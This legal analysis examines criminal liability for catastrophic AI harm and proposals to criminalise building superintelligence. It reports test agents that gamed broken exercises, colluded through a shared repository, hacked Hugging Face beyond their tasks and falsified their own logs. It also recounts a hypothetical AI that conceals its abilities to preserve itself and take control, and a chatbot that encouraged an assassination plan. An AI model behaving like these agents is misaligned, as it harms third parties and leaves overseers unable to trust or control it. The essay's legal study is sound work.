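# Criminal law as a response to catastrophic risks from advanced AI

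## Criminal law, catastrophic AI risk and who could be charged

Some lawyers, legislators and campaigners want states to use criminal law against catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. Magata (2021), in *Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law*, argued that non-binding guidelines would not hold back researchers who are racing one another, and that only criminal law binds strongly enough. A 2026 United States bill would punish people who violate its prohibitions with up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office. Superintelligence here means an AI system that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks.

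### What makes a law criminal

Much unlawful conduct is not a crime. A company that breaks a contract, for example, may have to pay compensation, but nobody has committed an offence. Civil and criminal cases differ partly in who controls them. The injured party decides whether to bring a civil suit. In a criminal case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains, officials can proceed against the victim's wishes, and they can take over or drop a prosecution begun by a private person. They can also search, arrest and detain.

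Those powers come with a heavy burden of proof. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant usually needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The criminal standard is higher because a conviction has graver consequences. In addition to the sentence, a convicted person can lose the vote, a profession, entry to other countries and access to insurance. The sentence itself is meant to leave the offender worse off, whereas civil damages are meant to repair the victim's loss. An award that costs the wrongdoer nothing can therefore still succeed as compensation, though it would fail as punishment.

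A conviction also condemns the offender. A parking ticket may deter, but it carries little censure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) uses censure to distinguish punishments from mere penalties. The boundary with civil law is somewhat blurred, since civil courts sometimes award exemplary damages to punish. Still, people who propose criminal law for AI, rather than damages or a regulator's fine, have in mind the combination of state prosecution, a high standard of proof, prison and public disgrace.

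### The parts of an offence

Driving is a good example because it is lawful, useful and dangerous. Suppose a driver in England reads messages on a phone while speeding down a residential street and hits and kills a pedestrian.

The prosecutor must first prove conduct, meaning that the defendant did something voluntarily or failed to do something the law required. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote for American states to adopt, excludes reflexes and convulsions from voluntary acts. It allows liability for an omission only where the offence expressly covers omissions or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. Legal systems differ on how many such duties to impose. A stranger who watches someone drown in a shallow pond commits a crime in France but not in England.

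Next comes mens rea, the guilty state of mind that most serious crimes require. The Code has four grades, and the driver could fall under any of them:

- Purpose. The driver steers at the pedestrian because he wants to kill her.
- Knowledge. He drives through a crowd to get away from the police. He does not want anyone to die, but he is practically certain that someone will.
- Recklessness. He knows that people cross here and keeps reading anyway. In the Code's terms he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and does so in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
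- Negligence. The risk never crosses his mind, though it should have, and his failure to see it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

Awareness of the risk separates recklessness from negligence, and much of the argument about AI depends on this distinction. A researcher who sincerely believes that a system is safe is at most negligent, however wrong she proves to be. Where a statute does not specify a mental state, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness, so she would not be guilty. Recklessness also requires the risk to be "unjustifiable". That test takes account of the nature and purpose of the conduct, and developers can point to benefits for medicine and economic growth. The risk must also be "substantial", but the Code does not put a number on that word, so its text does not settle whether a one per cent chance of killing everyone qualifies.

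English driving law relies less on the driver's state of mind. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, driving is dangerous when it falls far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The driver's confidence in his own skill does not help him, and any additional risk he knew about, such as a fault in the brakes, counts against him.

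The prosecutor must also prove that the pedestrian would not have died but for the driving, and that the driving was not so remote from the death that some independent event was really the cause. The driving must be more than a trivial cause, but it need not be the only or main one.

A defendant may also have a defence. Some defences justify the act, as self-defence does. Others excuse it, as duress might if a passenger was holding a gun to the driver's head. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence when it rules out the required state of mind. So is reasonable reliance on an official permission that later proves invalid, which would matter to any AI company whose regulator had approved its system.

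### Result crimes, endangerment, attempts and strict liability

Legislators can punish people for causing harm or for creating a danger of it. Causing death by dangerous driving is a result crime, complete only when the specified harm has happened. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, according to the Sentencing Council's *Causing death by dangerous driving* guideline. Dangerous driving by itself is an endangerment offence, which requires someone to create a danger but doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Its maximum was two years in 2021, according to the Sentencing Council's *Motoring offences paper*. The driving may be identical in the two cases. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to judge a driver's mistake by its nature and not its consequences, so which maximum applies can depend on whether a pedestrian stepped off the kerb at the wrong moment.

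An attempt also doesn't require that anyone be harmed, but it does require intent. A driver who tries to kill someone with the car and misses has committed attempted murder, but a driver who nearly kills someone through carelessness hasn't.

Criminal strict liability dispenses with proof of fault altogether. Speeding is the familiar case, where a broken speedometer is no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for extending this to companies: a heavy fine for breaking a safety rule does not ruin a life as prison does, and violators find it harder to escape conviction. The *Model Penal Code* confines it to minor violations and to offences in other statutes whose legislators plainly wanted it. (Strict liability exists in civil law too, where the consequence is compensation and not a conviction.)

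### What punishment is for

AI proposals rely on deterrence more than on any other purpose of punishment. The threat of punishment is meant to discourage people from committing the crime. A legislature that punishes for this reason has to show that the benefits outweigh the suffering and expense, and that no milder method would work as well. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that all punishment is in itself an evil, justified only if it prevents a greater one.

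Retribution is backward-looking and holds that people who culpably do wrong deserve to bear a burden for it, whether or not punishing them deters anyone else. Incapacitation is more practical, because a person in prison cannot run a laboratory, although some philosophers doubt that it is a punitive aim at all. Condemnation is the public declaration that what the offender did was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a trial and conviction could achieve this without a sentence.

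These purposes can call for very different sentences. Magata raises this conflict, without resolving it, in the case of someone who does forbidden AI research that probably harms nobody. As retribution, the penalty should be light, because the danger is abstract and actual harm is unlikely. But the interest at stake is what he calls the "autonomous existence of humankind", and a legislature that wants to protect it will threaten a severe penalty.

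### Two routes to catastrophe

In the first route, a person deliberately uses an AI system as a tool to cause harm, and so has a guilty mind. For example, someone who wants to kill on a large scale lacks the expertise to make a weapon, and a capable model supplies it. *California SB 53* (2025), a statute on large AI developers, includes expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in its definition of catastrophic risk. Its threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That is far below extinction, but the mechanism is the same at either scale.

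In the second route, nobody means any harm, but people lose control of a system that its makers thought safe. California's legislators also cover a model that evades the control of its developer or user, or that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Magata describes an extreme version in which an AI system reaches human level, acquires an interest in preserving itself, and hides its growing abilities so that people go on thinking it harmless. It then improves itself until nobody can stop it, and if human flourishing is not among its goals, people end up destroyed or enslaved. He says some experts take this scenario seriously but does not estimate its probability. The legal problem arises whenever a system does something terrible that nobody involved intended, even if the other steps in this scenario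 do not occur.

### The possible defendants

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, releases a model. A man with no scientific training uses it to produce and spread a pathogen, and thousands die. Before the release, a researcher at the company had seen the model give this kind of help in a test.

The man's own criminal liability is straightforward, because he acted with intent to kill and people died. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, concludes that the AI system's part in the crime does not essentially change the analysis of the user's liability, much as a human accomplice's help would not.

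The first difficulty in charging the researcher is conduct. If she saw the result and kept quiet, her omission is criminal only if she had a legal duty to speak. Causation is also difficult. So many people and departments design, train, test and monitor a system that it can be hard to identify whose mistake was critical, or what each of them could have foreseen. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, calls this the "problem of many hands".

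The case against the executive who approved the release would depend on what she knew and whether the risk was justifiable. According to Just Security, general awareness that people might misuse a model would probably not be enough. A prosecutor would probably have to show something like repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm, followed by a decision not to adopt feasible safeguards. Convicting her as the killer's accomplice would be even harder, because that generally requires that she wanted his crime to succeed. This forecast is based on older cases about cars, dogs and websites, so it deserves some caution.

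A company has no mind of its own, so the law needs a rule about whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. In *New York Central* (1909), the United States Supreme Court held a railway criminally liable for what its employees did within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. English law has a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how senior managers organised the activity. Conviction is still difficult under either rule. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives had known of the defect and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company.

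Another question is whether the AI system itself can be a defendant. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as a human being and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. Sachoulidou thinks it premature to add AI systems, because they lack self-awareness and free will and because each can do only one or a few specific tasks. The claim about tasks is now outdated, since one kind of system can draft legal briefs, compose music and write code, but the point about self-awareness does not depend on it.

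When the system causes the deaths by itself, without a malicious user, there is no easy defendant. If the researcher and the executive honestly and reasonably failed to foresee what happened, there is a responsibility gap: the system has done what would be a crime for a human, but no human has the guilty mind needed for conviction. Prosecutors may then charge whoever was most closely involved. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty. She had at least been inattentive, but where the person most closely involved has done nothing blameworthy, Sachoulidou would rather accept the gap than convict someone merely to avoid having nobody to punish.

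### Acting before the harm

Prosecutors and courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. This is tolerable for ordinary crimes such as murder, because a court still exists to try the killer and the sentence might deter other people. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes punishment as a partial failure of prevention, since the threat of punishment has already failed to deter the person on trial.

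Some AI catastrophes, such as a pathogen that killed a million people, would leave institutions standing, and trials would follow. There would be no trials after human extinction, or presumably after a permanent loss of control to a system that did not preserve human courts. Magata calls it "completely pointless" to wait for the result in such a case. Existing offences that apply before the harm occurs would not solve much of the problem either. Attempts, as he describes them, require a specific danger to have arisen already, and preparation offences require an intention to cause the harm, which a researcher who expects her system to be safe does not have.

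He therefore wants new offences that apply before anyone builds human-level AI, such as developing it without an adequate safety system. But he accepts that a criminal prohibition normally has to be proportionate, which requires showing with considerable certainty that the conduct is harmful. He also admits that people disagree about what counts as an adequate safety system, which leaves researchers unsure how to avoid committing a crime. He asks whether harm of immeasurable size might justify an exception to proportionality, but does not answer. Legislators who take up his proposal would have to answer that question while the danger was still disputed.

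## What existing crimes cover and where they stop

Prosecutors already have most of what they need against people who use AI to commit crimes. They have much less to work with when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. Until recently that was mostly a problem for law journals, but in 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' computers without anyone having told them to. (An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision.)

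### The malicious user

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a terrorist who bypasses a model's safety restrictions and asks an AI agent to organise an attack. The agent hires people through odd-job websites. One buys fertiliser, another rents storage space, and another buys tickets to a sports match. Each errand is legal, and none of the people hired knows about the plan.

People who unknowingly help a terrorist carry out an attack are not guilty of anything, but the terrorist is guilty of the whole attack, as if he had carried it out himself. Lawyers call the people he used innocent agents. The rule is centuries old. In the English case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child. The rule still applies when an AI system is part of the chain, and the chat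 logs may make the terrorist's role easier to prove.

Police can act before an attack happens. In Britain they can arrest someone for preparing an act of terrorism, and American federal law makes it a crime merely to develop a biological weapon. Someone who uses an AI model to make a pathogen for an attack therefore commits a crime before anyone falls ill.

His liability is less clear if the agent goes further than he asked. Krook thinks a user is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome. That was English law until 2016, when the Supreme Court decided in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of the required intention. A fraudster whose agent shuts down a bank's computers to hide the fraud might escape conviction for the shutdown, even if he knew it could happen.

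A conviction also depends on catching the offender. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model against thirty targets around the world, with a few successes. The hacking was plainly criminal, but criminal law is of limited use against people whom American police cannot reach.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. The best account of what happened is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact confidential details from their report.

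Design mistakes made some of the exercises impossible. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a repository they all used to install software. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the automated scorer worked. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

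The agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Other cases soon came to light. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that OpenAI's agents hacked at least one other company. Anthropic then reviewed its test records and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure in August. California alleges that OpenAI models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

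### Hacking that nobody intended

Slabe, a former lawyer, argues that a human who had done the same would have committed a series of crimes, but that no existing offence squarely fits what happened. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Its provision on reckless damage also requires intentional access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised.

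On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Staff meant them to hack only practice targets, which is lawful. A prosecutor might try to prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which Just Security defines as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents were escaping, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A prosecutor relying on wilful blindness would need to show that OpenAI ignored the signs, because missing them is not wilful.

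The rule about innocent agents does not help either. Saunders meant to kill his wife and killed his child instead, so the court could carry his intention over from one to the other. OpenAI's staff had no criminal purpose to carry over. They were not accomplices, because they did not want the attack to succeed. In any case, an AI system is not a person in law, so there was no other offender for them to help.

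Charging the company runs into the same difficulty. American courts look for an employee whose crime they can attribute to the company, and English courts look for a senior manager acting within his or her authority. As Slabe points out, both rules require a human with a guilty mind. In 1987 a federal appeals court let prosecutors combine what different employees of a bank had known. But combined knowledge would not establish an intention to hack Hugging Face, even if many employees had each noticed a warning sign.

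A court could perhaps treat the agents themselves as employees. Just Security notes that it would then have to decide whether they had acted within the scope of their "employment" and for the company's benefit. Agents that cheat on their developer's test give the developer false information about its product, which does little to benefit the company. Slabe would rather create a new corporate offence than stretch the old rules.

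Even with a suitable offence, a prosecutor would have trouble with the evidence. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found that they had succeeded, always on a small scale, in parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to other AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable.

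Krook traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that a manufacturer cannot fairly be held responsible for machine behaviour that it could neither foresee nor control. In Krook's example of the gap, a user tells an agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. The user never intended a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people the agent hired may have known nothing about it.

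The claim that nobody could have foreseen such an incident becomes less believable with each one. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 of them public. (IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.) An executive who has seen that record knows that the next test might go wrong too. Going ahead despite that risk is recklessness, which is not enough under the hacking statutes because they require intention or knowledge. The law leaves a smaller gap for deaths than for stolen data, since recklessness or gross negligence can be enough for manslaughter. Prosecutors could have considered that charge if agents had disabled a hospital's computers and patients had died.

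State officials have mostly turned to civil law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. He asked the court to order changes to the company's practices and to impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

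Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said she was conducting a criminal investigation into the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. The investigation covers OpenAI and other companies she declined to name, and she announced no charges. If no human sent the agents into the banks, her prosecutors will have the same problem with intention.

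### The Florida investigation

In Florida, the question is whether a company can be guilty of a crime that a human user committed. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. In the hours before the shooting, the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how many victims it typically takes to get media attention, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

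A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as if they had committed it themselves.

Uthmeier's claim is doubtful even on its own terms. To be guilty of aiding a crime, a person generally has to want it to succeed. A librarian who tells a visitor when the student union is busiest is not guilty of murder if she has no idea why he is asking. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a chatbot that had openly encouraged the killer. In England very little encouragement is enough. The Court of Appeal said in *R v Giannetto* that if a man hears that someone is going to kill his wife and answers "oh goody", he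 has encouraged the killer.

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot replied that this was "very wise". He was carrying a crossbow when police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks that a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the judge did not address whether Replika's makers were liable.

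Since ChatGPT is not a person, Florida would have to show what people at OpenAI intended. Just Security compares two American cases. Staff at Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements, reworded ads to disguise them and coached customers on how to get past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and three others were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. On the public facts, OpenAI looks much more like FedEx. It offers the same chatbot to everyone, and it says that after learning of the shooting it identified an account it believed was Ikner's and gave the information to the police.

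As far as press reports show, Uthmeier had brought no criminal charge against OpenAI by late September 2026. He filed a civil case on 1 June (WFSU, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026), and on 28 September he asked the court to stop the company from developing new models until it had more safety measures in place (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). Earlier in September, he had proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026), which suggests he was not confident that existing law was enough.

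### Is building dangerous AI already reckless endangerment?

Endangerment offences require neither an intention to harm nor a victim, so they avoid much of this trouble. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a crime to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Someone who fires a gun towards a busy street is guilty even if the bullet hits nobody. Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI think that the same offence already covers the companies building it. Their argument has four premises:

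1. Building ever more capable AI creates a substantial risk of killing people, perhaps everyone.
2. The risk is unjustifiable.
3. Developers know about the risk, because they have warned of it themselves.
4. They go ahead anyway, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.

Knowledge is the easiest of these to prove. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bonta similarly notes that OpenAI had warned of a smaller danger, AI-powered cyberattacks, for nearly a decade.

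A defendant could reply that worrying about a technology is different from knowing that one's own next model is dangerous. In the California case of *People v. Knoller*, Marjorie Knoller had very specific warnings about her two large dogs, which had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents. She ignored advice to muzzle them, and they killed a neighbour. The state's Supreme Court held that implied malice, which can support a murder conviction, requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. A developer whose own agents have repeatedly broken out of their tests is closer to Knoller's position than one that has only signed an open letter.

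It is harder to decide whether the risk is "substantial". Suppose a jury accepts that a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The Code refers to the "nature and degree" of a risk, which suggests that the size of the harm counts as well as its probability, and a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average. Few jurors would acquit a man who had put a device in a city's reservoir if it had a 1 per cent chance of poisoning the whole population.

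The defence would answer that the word must set some minimum probability. Otherwise even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would count, because it means eight deaths on average, and physicists who start up a new particle accelerator might be committing a crime. American courts also tend to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. But a 1 per cent chance is ten million times greater than one in a billion, and a court could draw a line between them, so the definition alone probably would not defeat the prosecution.

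A bigger problem is justifying the 1 per cent. An engineer can test how often the device in the reservoir goes off, but no AI system has ever killed everyone, so estimates of that risk rest on argument, and experts disagree enormously about them. The prosecutor has to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt, and testimony from a credible expert who thinks the danger is imaginary creates that doubt. The estimates also tend to cover AI development as a whole, while a criminal charge has to concern particular conduct, such as training one model, which might account for only a tiny part of the total risk.

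Courts are also more comfortable with dangers that have already hurt people. A judge can easily see that a police chase in a van is as dangerous as one in a car. With superintelligence, much of the case would depend on whether the judge compared it to a badly built bridge, a dangerous dog or a new medicine. Courts have reasonable grounds for this caution, since people have a right to know in advance what is criminal, and judges who convicted on forecasts could imprison inventors over fears that turned out to be baseless. But waiting for precedents does not help prevent a harm that can happen only once.

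A prosecutor would probably have a better chance with a narrower charge. It should be easier to show that running hundreds of hacking agents in a poorly contained test environment endangers hospital patients than that it endangers humanity. Proving the danger to patients would still take more evidence than the theft of some datasets.

To justify the risk, developers would point to the benefits and argue that if they stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. Surgeons also risk lives for a benefit, but their patients consent, and the world's eight billion people have not been asked to accept the risk from AI. The argument about rivals is a claim to have chosen the lesser evil. The Code allows that defence, but for crimes of recklessness it excludes anyone who recklessly created the situation that forced the choice. This might exclude a company that helped start the race.

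Legislators' decisions help the defence more. California's 2025 statute defines catastrophic AI risk and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to stop development. A jury would have difficulty finding that work the legislature had considered and chosen to regulate was a gross deviation from law-abiding behaviour.

Developers are going ahead, but they would deny that they are disregarding the risk. OpenAI, for example, said after the July attack that it was isolating its tests more strictly, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. Precautions don't necessarily rule out recklessness, since a driver who slows from 100 miles an hour to 80 on a residential street is still reckless. But they do make a gross deviation harder to prove, particularly if every competitor takes similar ones.

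Even a conviction might not achieve much, because reckless endangerment is a misdemeanour under the Code, with a maximum of one year in prison. Some states, including New York, have a more serious version. England has no general offence of that name, but since 2022 it has been a crime there to recklessly create a risk of serious harm to the public. The maximum is ten years, and a defendant who proves a reasonable excuse is not guilty. The offence replaced the common-law crime of public nuisance, and it would raise the same arguments as reckless endangerment about what counts as a risk and what excuses it.

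### Magata's case that existing offences come too late

Magata concluded in 2021 that existing offences could not prevent catastrophic harm from AI, but he did not consider reckless endangerment. Result crimes are no use for prevention because they require the harm to have occurred, and on his account an attempt requires a specific danger. In the scenario he fears, an AI system would hide that danger, and it might be too late to act by the time a prosecutor could identify it.

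Preparation offences apply earlier, but only to people who intend the result. In the German legal tradition on which Magata draws, intention can include *dolus eventualis*, where a person foresees a result as possible and accepts it. He assumes that AI researchers lack even this form of intention. His assumption is less obvious for an executive who publicly puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and continues the work. She has foreseen the result, so whether she intends it depends on whether she has accepted it. If she sincerely trusts that it will not happen, German lawyers would call her negligent at most, and presumably almost every executive would testify to such trust.

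His last objection is that no existing offence protects the "autonomous existence of humankind". Extinction would involve deaths, which the law of homicide covers in principle. But people might also permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying or being injured. Homicide would not apply to that, and neither would reckless endangerment, which requires a danger of death or serious injury.

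## Making it a crime to build superintelligence

Magata would fill the gap with crimes that are complete before any harm occurs. Kamil Mamak, a Polish criminal lawyer, has proposed something similar. In September 2026 two members of the United States Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill with prison sentences for building certain AI systems at all. Under a law like this, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant built a forbidden system, or built a permitted one without the required safeguards, but not that he hurt anyone or meant to. Whether someone had committed the crime would therefore depend almost entirely on how the legislature describes the system.

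### Magata's duty to install safeguards

Magata uses the "autonomous existence of humankind" to mean the present state in which human beings run their own lives. If the criminal law protected this alongside life and property, it would cover a permanent loss of control in which nobody died. Existing offences do not cover that case.

He does not want to ban all research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, because that would restrict researchers too much. He suggests making it a crime to develop AGI without a program that prevents it from becoming hostile to humans, or without a safety system that keeps it controllable. German lawyers call such offences genuine omissions, because the crime consists of not doing what the statute requires, as when someone fails to file a tax return. The prosecutor does not have to find a duty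 outside the statute or prove that any harm followed. If a laboratory's staff started training a system they had no means of shutting down, they would be guilty immediately, even if the system turned out to be harmless.

It is much harder to say what would make a researcher innocent. People disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system far more capable than its makers won't turn against them. If the law requires only the best safeguards available, a researcher can comply and still cause a catastrophe. If it requires safeguards that are certain to work, nobody can comply, and the offence becomes the total ban that Magata wanted to avoid. A regulator could publish and update a list of required measures so that researchers knew what to install, but the list would still be limited by what scientists know about making such systems safe.

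Magata wants the duty to apply before human-level AI exists, while people can still control these systems. But he points out that this period has no starting point. It even includes a student training a small neural network on a laptop. He says legislators must state the stage at which regulation begins, but does not propose one himself. Forecasts do not help much in choosing it. His paper, finished in October 2020, cited a survey in which half the experts expected human-level AI by 2040. Six years later, Sanders and Casar described models that already automate AI research.

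He also expects some researchers to go underground to escape the rules. He would ban secret AGI research, and he suggests making it compulsory to report such research and punishing people who break the reporting rules. This might be the most practical part of his proposal, because a court can decide whether a company filed an accurate report without deciding whether its system endangered humanity. But people running a hidden laboratory won't report it, so the authorities would need another way to find them, such as records of electricity use or of sales of specialised chips.

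### Mamak's case for starting with national law

Mamak (2024), in *AGI crimes?*, proposes that states enact "AGI crimes" directed at existential threats from AGI. Many people conclude that states should address such threats by international agreement first, because an AI system built in one country could endanger people in all of them. Mamak argues that states should use national criminal law too. AGI crimes would complement other legal responses, and he thinks they might also motivate and speed up further regulation.

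A parliament can act faster than a treaty conference because it doesn't need the consent of rival countries, and its own country already has police and courts. A national criminal law has also led to international rules before. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that their foreign competitors could still pay bribes, the American government pressed other countries to follow, and in 1997 most of the world's rich countries signed a convention against foreign bribery. So what Mamak hopes for can happen, but in that case it took 20 years.

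Magata is less hopeful about national law, because anyone beyond its reach could still build superintelligence. But a national criminal ban could reduce the risk if the country with most of the leading developers, currently the United States, enacted it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They presented it partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

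The sponsors' description of superintelligence changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued with the first announcement, included any system that could match humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the United States government.

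The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six characteristics listed in the bill is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Casar has said the bill would also halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

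No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of the six characteristics. "Deploy" includes use inside a company, which matters because a developer might never sell its most capable model but instead use it to build the next one. "Fund" and "possess" cover people who have built nothing, such as an investor or a hobbyist who has downloaded a model that is good at hacking.

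A separate, temporary pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It would last until a federal review process was working, after which companies would need authorisation from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop or distribute such models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

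The maximum sentence of 20 years would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide. The sponsors compare this penalty to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, the executive who approved the release could face prison, but the researcher who saw a worrying test result and had no say in the release probably would not.

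To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would presumably have to show that the defendant consciously disregarded a risk that the system had a forbidden characteristic, which is far easier to prove than a risk of killing people. She could show the jury internal tests in which a model automated research, followed by an email in which the executive approved a larger version, and would not need an expert to estimate the probability of extinction. The executive's belief that all talk of catastrophe was nonsense would not help him, because Congress would have banned the capacity itself. That belief would help him if the charge was that he had built something able to disempower humanity, because a person who honestly believes that no AI system could overthrow a government is not consciously disregarding the risk that his own system could.

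Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution, cancelling a company's charter and permanently ending its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. Without that power, dissolving a developer might make things worse, because a liquidator normally sells a company's property to pay its creditors, and the most valuable property would be the banned model. The new department would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

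Some people who build these systems support the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) listed faster medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families among the possible benefits of more capable systems.

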